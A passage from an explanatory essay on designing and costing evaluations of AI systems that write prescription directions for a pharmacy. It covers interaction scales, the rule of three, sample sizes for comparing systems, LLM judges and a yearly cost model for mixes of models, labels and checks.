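|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 12.5% | Substitutes | Substitutes |
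| 2% | 50% | Independent | Substitutes |
| 1% | 75% | Complements | Substitutes |

Checks halve the small model's error rate, from 8% to 4%. If they also halve the large model's, from 4% to 2%, the effects of the checks and the larger model are independent on a proportional scale. On a scale of percentage points, each improvement alone prevents 4 points of error, so independent effects would together prevent all 8. Any error rate above zero with both improvements therefore looks like substitution on that scale.

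*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a formula for each scale. With p₀₀ for the error rate with neither improvement, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for the rates with one, and p₁₁ for the rate with both, they are

proportional interaction = (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁)

additive interaction = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

The first gives 1.75, 1 and 0.5 for the three rows, where 1 means independence. The second gives 3.5, 2 and 1 percentage points, where 0 means independence. Disagreement between the scales is normal. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of the scales.

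The proportional scale is better for testing whether the checks catch the same errors that the larger model avoids. Percentage points are better for deciding what to buy, because preventing an error saves the same amount whichever model made it. Even in the last row, the checks lower the error rate by 3 percentage points with the large model and 4 with the small one. If the target error rate is 4%, the pharmacy can use either the large model or the checks in all three cases, so a test for interaction doesn't show whether one can replace the other at a given target.

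Published factorial studies have mostly found small interactions. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that answers questions about long documents. One feature checked the answer for missing points, and another used the table of contents to find relevant pages. The check raised quality by 0.51 on a five-point scale without the table of contents and by 0.27 with it, which suggests that the two features partly substitute for each other. But this was the only statistically significant interaction of the 11 tested, and chance alone would produce about that many. The interaction also shrank when other models did the scoring.

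The result can also depend on what the researchers count. *HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) combined fine-tuning and retrieval in a first-aid assistant that runs on a phone. Four language models scored its answers to 41 questions and flagged dangerous instructions.

| | Quality, from 0 to 5 | Answers that at least one judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.26 | 16 |
| With retrieval | 1.39 | 19 |
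| With fine-tuning | 2.34 | 9 |
| With both | 2.51 | 8 |

Retrieval raised quality by a similar amount with and without fine-tuning, so the gains from the two methods are nearly additive. With retrieval, the number of flagged answers rose by three for the base model and fell by one for the fine-tuned model. These differences could be due to chance, and the number of answers that all four judges flagged didn't change. The retrieved text also came from the fine-tuning data, so it had little to add.

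Researchers sometimes use "complementary" in a different sense from the one in the table of error rates. *C-MIG* (2026) describes two additions to the training of a medical model as complementary, but they raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter model by 3.03 and 2.51 points separately and by only 4.16 together. Each addition therefore added less once the other was in place.

### How many prescriptions the test needs

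If a system has an error rate of p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 prescriptions, a pharmacy needs about 30,000 cases without an error.

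Good systems will often fail this test. A system that makes one error in 20,000 prescriptions, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of processing 30,000 without an error. If it makes a single error, the pharmacy needs about 47,000 prescriptions in total to support the same claim.

Comparing two systems is expensive too. For error rates p₁ and p₂ and independent samples, the number of cases each system needs is about

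n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A test that compares rates of 1% and 0.5% needs about 4,700 cases per system, or 9,400 in all, to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

Giving both systems the same cases reduces the number, because only the cases where one is right and the other wrong help to separate them. If ψ is the share of such cases and d the difference in error rates, the pharmacy needs about

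n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ψ − d²) / d²

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the range that ψ can normally take. If the better system fails only where the worse one also fails, ψ is 0.5% and the test needs about 1,600 prescriptions. If their errors are unrelated, ψ is about 1.5% and the test needs 4,700, still half as many as with separate samples. The saving in real tests tends to fall between these two cases. In Buskila's comparison of a general and a medical model, one model was right and the other wrong on 375 of 1,273 exam questions, a saving of about 42% per model.

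Testing for an interaction takes more cases than comparing two systems. According to *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health*, a factorial trial that tests interactions often needs four times as many participants as a two-group trial. In the invented example, distinguishing an error rate of 8% from one of 4% takes about 550 cases per system. Showing that the combined error rate differs from the expected 2% takes about 2,200 cases for each of the four combinations of model and checks if the combined rate is 3.5%, or about 2,600 if it is 1%, assuming independent samples. If all the error rates were a hundred times lower, the interaction test would need more than 200,000 cases per combination.

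In Buskila's study, the interaction between retrieval and medical training was −2.7 percentage points. Treating retrieval's effects on the two models as independent gives a rough interval from −6.4 to +0.9, so even 1,273 questions were too few to show whether the interaction was positive or negative.

These formulas assume that the prescriptions are independent, but a system that misreads one methotrexate prescription will probably misread others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large. With a standard error three times as large, a test would need nine times as many cases for the same precision. A sample that covers many drugs and prescribers reduces the problem.

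A language model could grade most of the answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to correct for such a judge's mistakes by estimating its catch rate and false-alarm rate on a small set of answers that people have labelled. This works less well when errors are very rare. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of 1,000 correct directions, its true false-alarm rate is uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points either way, which is 60 times the error rate the pharmacy is trying to measure. Pharmacists would have to read the flagged answers, and a sample of the rest to find errors the judge missed.

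A practical compromise is to measure common errors in the factorial experiment and then test only the winning system for rare, severe ones. But checks and larger models may interact differently on severe errors.

### What each mix costs

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put errors and declined cases on one scale by giving each a price, then add the cost of running the model and of waiting for an answer. They price a wrong medical diagnosis at $333 by multiplying a malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. This figure covers only what the doctor may have to pay, so it leaves out harm to patients who never sue.

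They conclude that a builder should usually choose the most powerful model, because errors cost far more than model calls. Their formula has no term for labelling or engineering, though, which a pharmacy must pay for whether it handles a thousand prescriptions or a million. Adding these costs, and leaving out waiting time, gives

yearly cost = D + A + V × (m + r × w + e × h)

D is the cost of labelling and A is the cost of engineering and upkeep, both spread over the years the system is in use. V is the number of prescriptions a year, and m is the cost of model calls per prescription, which voting multiplies. People handle or review a share r of the prescriptions, at a cost of w each. The last term is the rate of remaining errors, e, times their average cost, h, and a pharmacy can calculate it separately for each grade of severity.

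This invented example again starts with a small model that gets 8% of prescriptions wrong. Using a large model, adding expert labels and adding checks each halve the errors, independently of one another. The large model costs 8 cents per prescription and the small one almost nothing. Labels cost $150,000 a year and checks $50,000. Every system passes 10% of prescriptions to a technician at $1 each. Errors cost $5 each on average because pharmacists catch most of them.

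| Yearly cost | 100,000 prescriptions | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | $50,000 | $500,000 | $5.00 million |
| Large model alone | **$38,000** | $380,000 | $3.80 million |
| Large model and checks | $78,000 | **$330,000** | $2.85 million |
| Small model, labels and checks | $220,000 | $400,000 | **$2.20 million** |
| Large model, labels and checks | $223,000 | $430,000 | $2.50 million |

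The three mixes missing from the table are never the cheapest. A small pharmacy should buy the large model and build little around it. Above 500,000 prescriptions a year, adding checks to the large model saves more than it costs. Above about 1.9 million, the cheapest mix is the small model with both labels and checks. If an error cost more than $8 instead of $5, the large model would be worth adding even to a system with labels and checks.

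Interactions change these thresholds. If checks cut the large model's error rate to 3.5% instead of 2%, they would pay for themselves only above 2 million prescriptions a year, compared with about 330,000 if they cut it to 1%.

Putting a price on harm can make a system that occasionally kills a patient look like the cheapest choice. A pharmacy can avoid this by setting a maximum rate of severe errors and comparing costs only among the systems that meet it. Testing one system against a limit of 1 in 10,000 would mean reviewing 30,000 cases, which would cost $30,000 at $1 each. For a pharmacy with 100,000 prescriptions a year, that is almost four months of prescriptions and nearly the cost of running the large model for a year. The pharmacy would do better to share the test with others that use the same system, and to keep a pharmacist checking every direction in the meantime.
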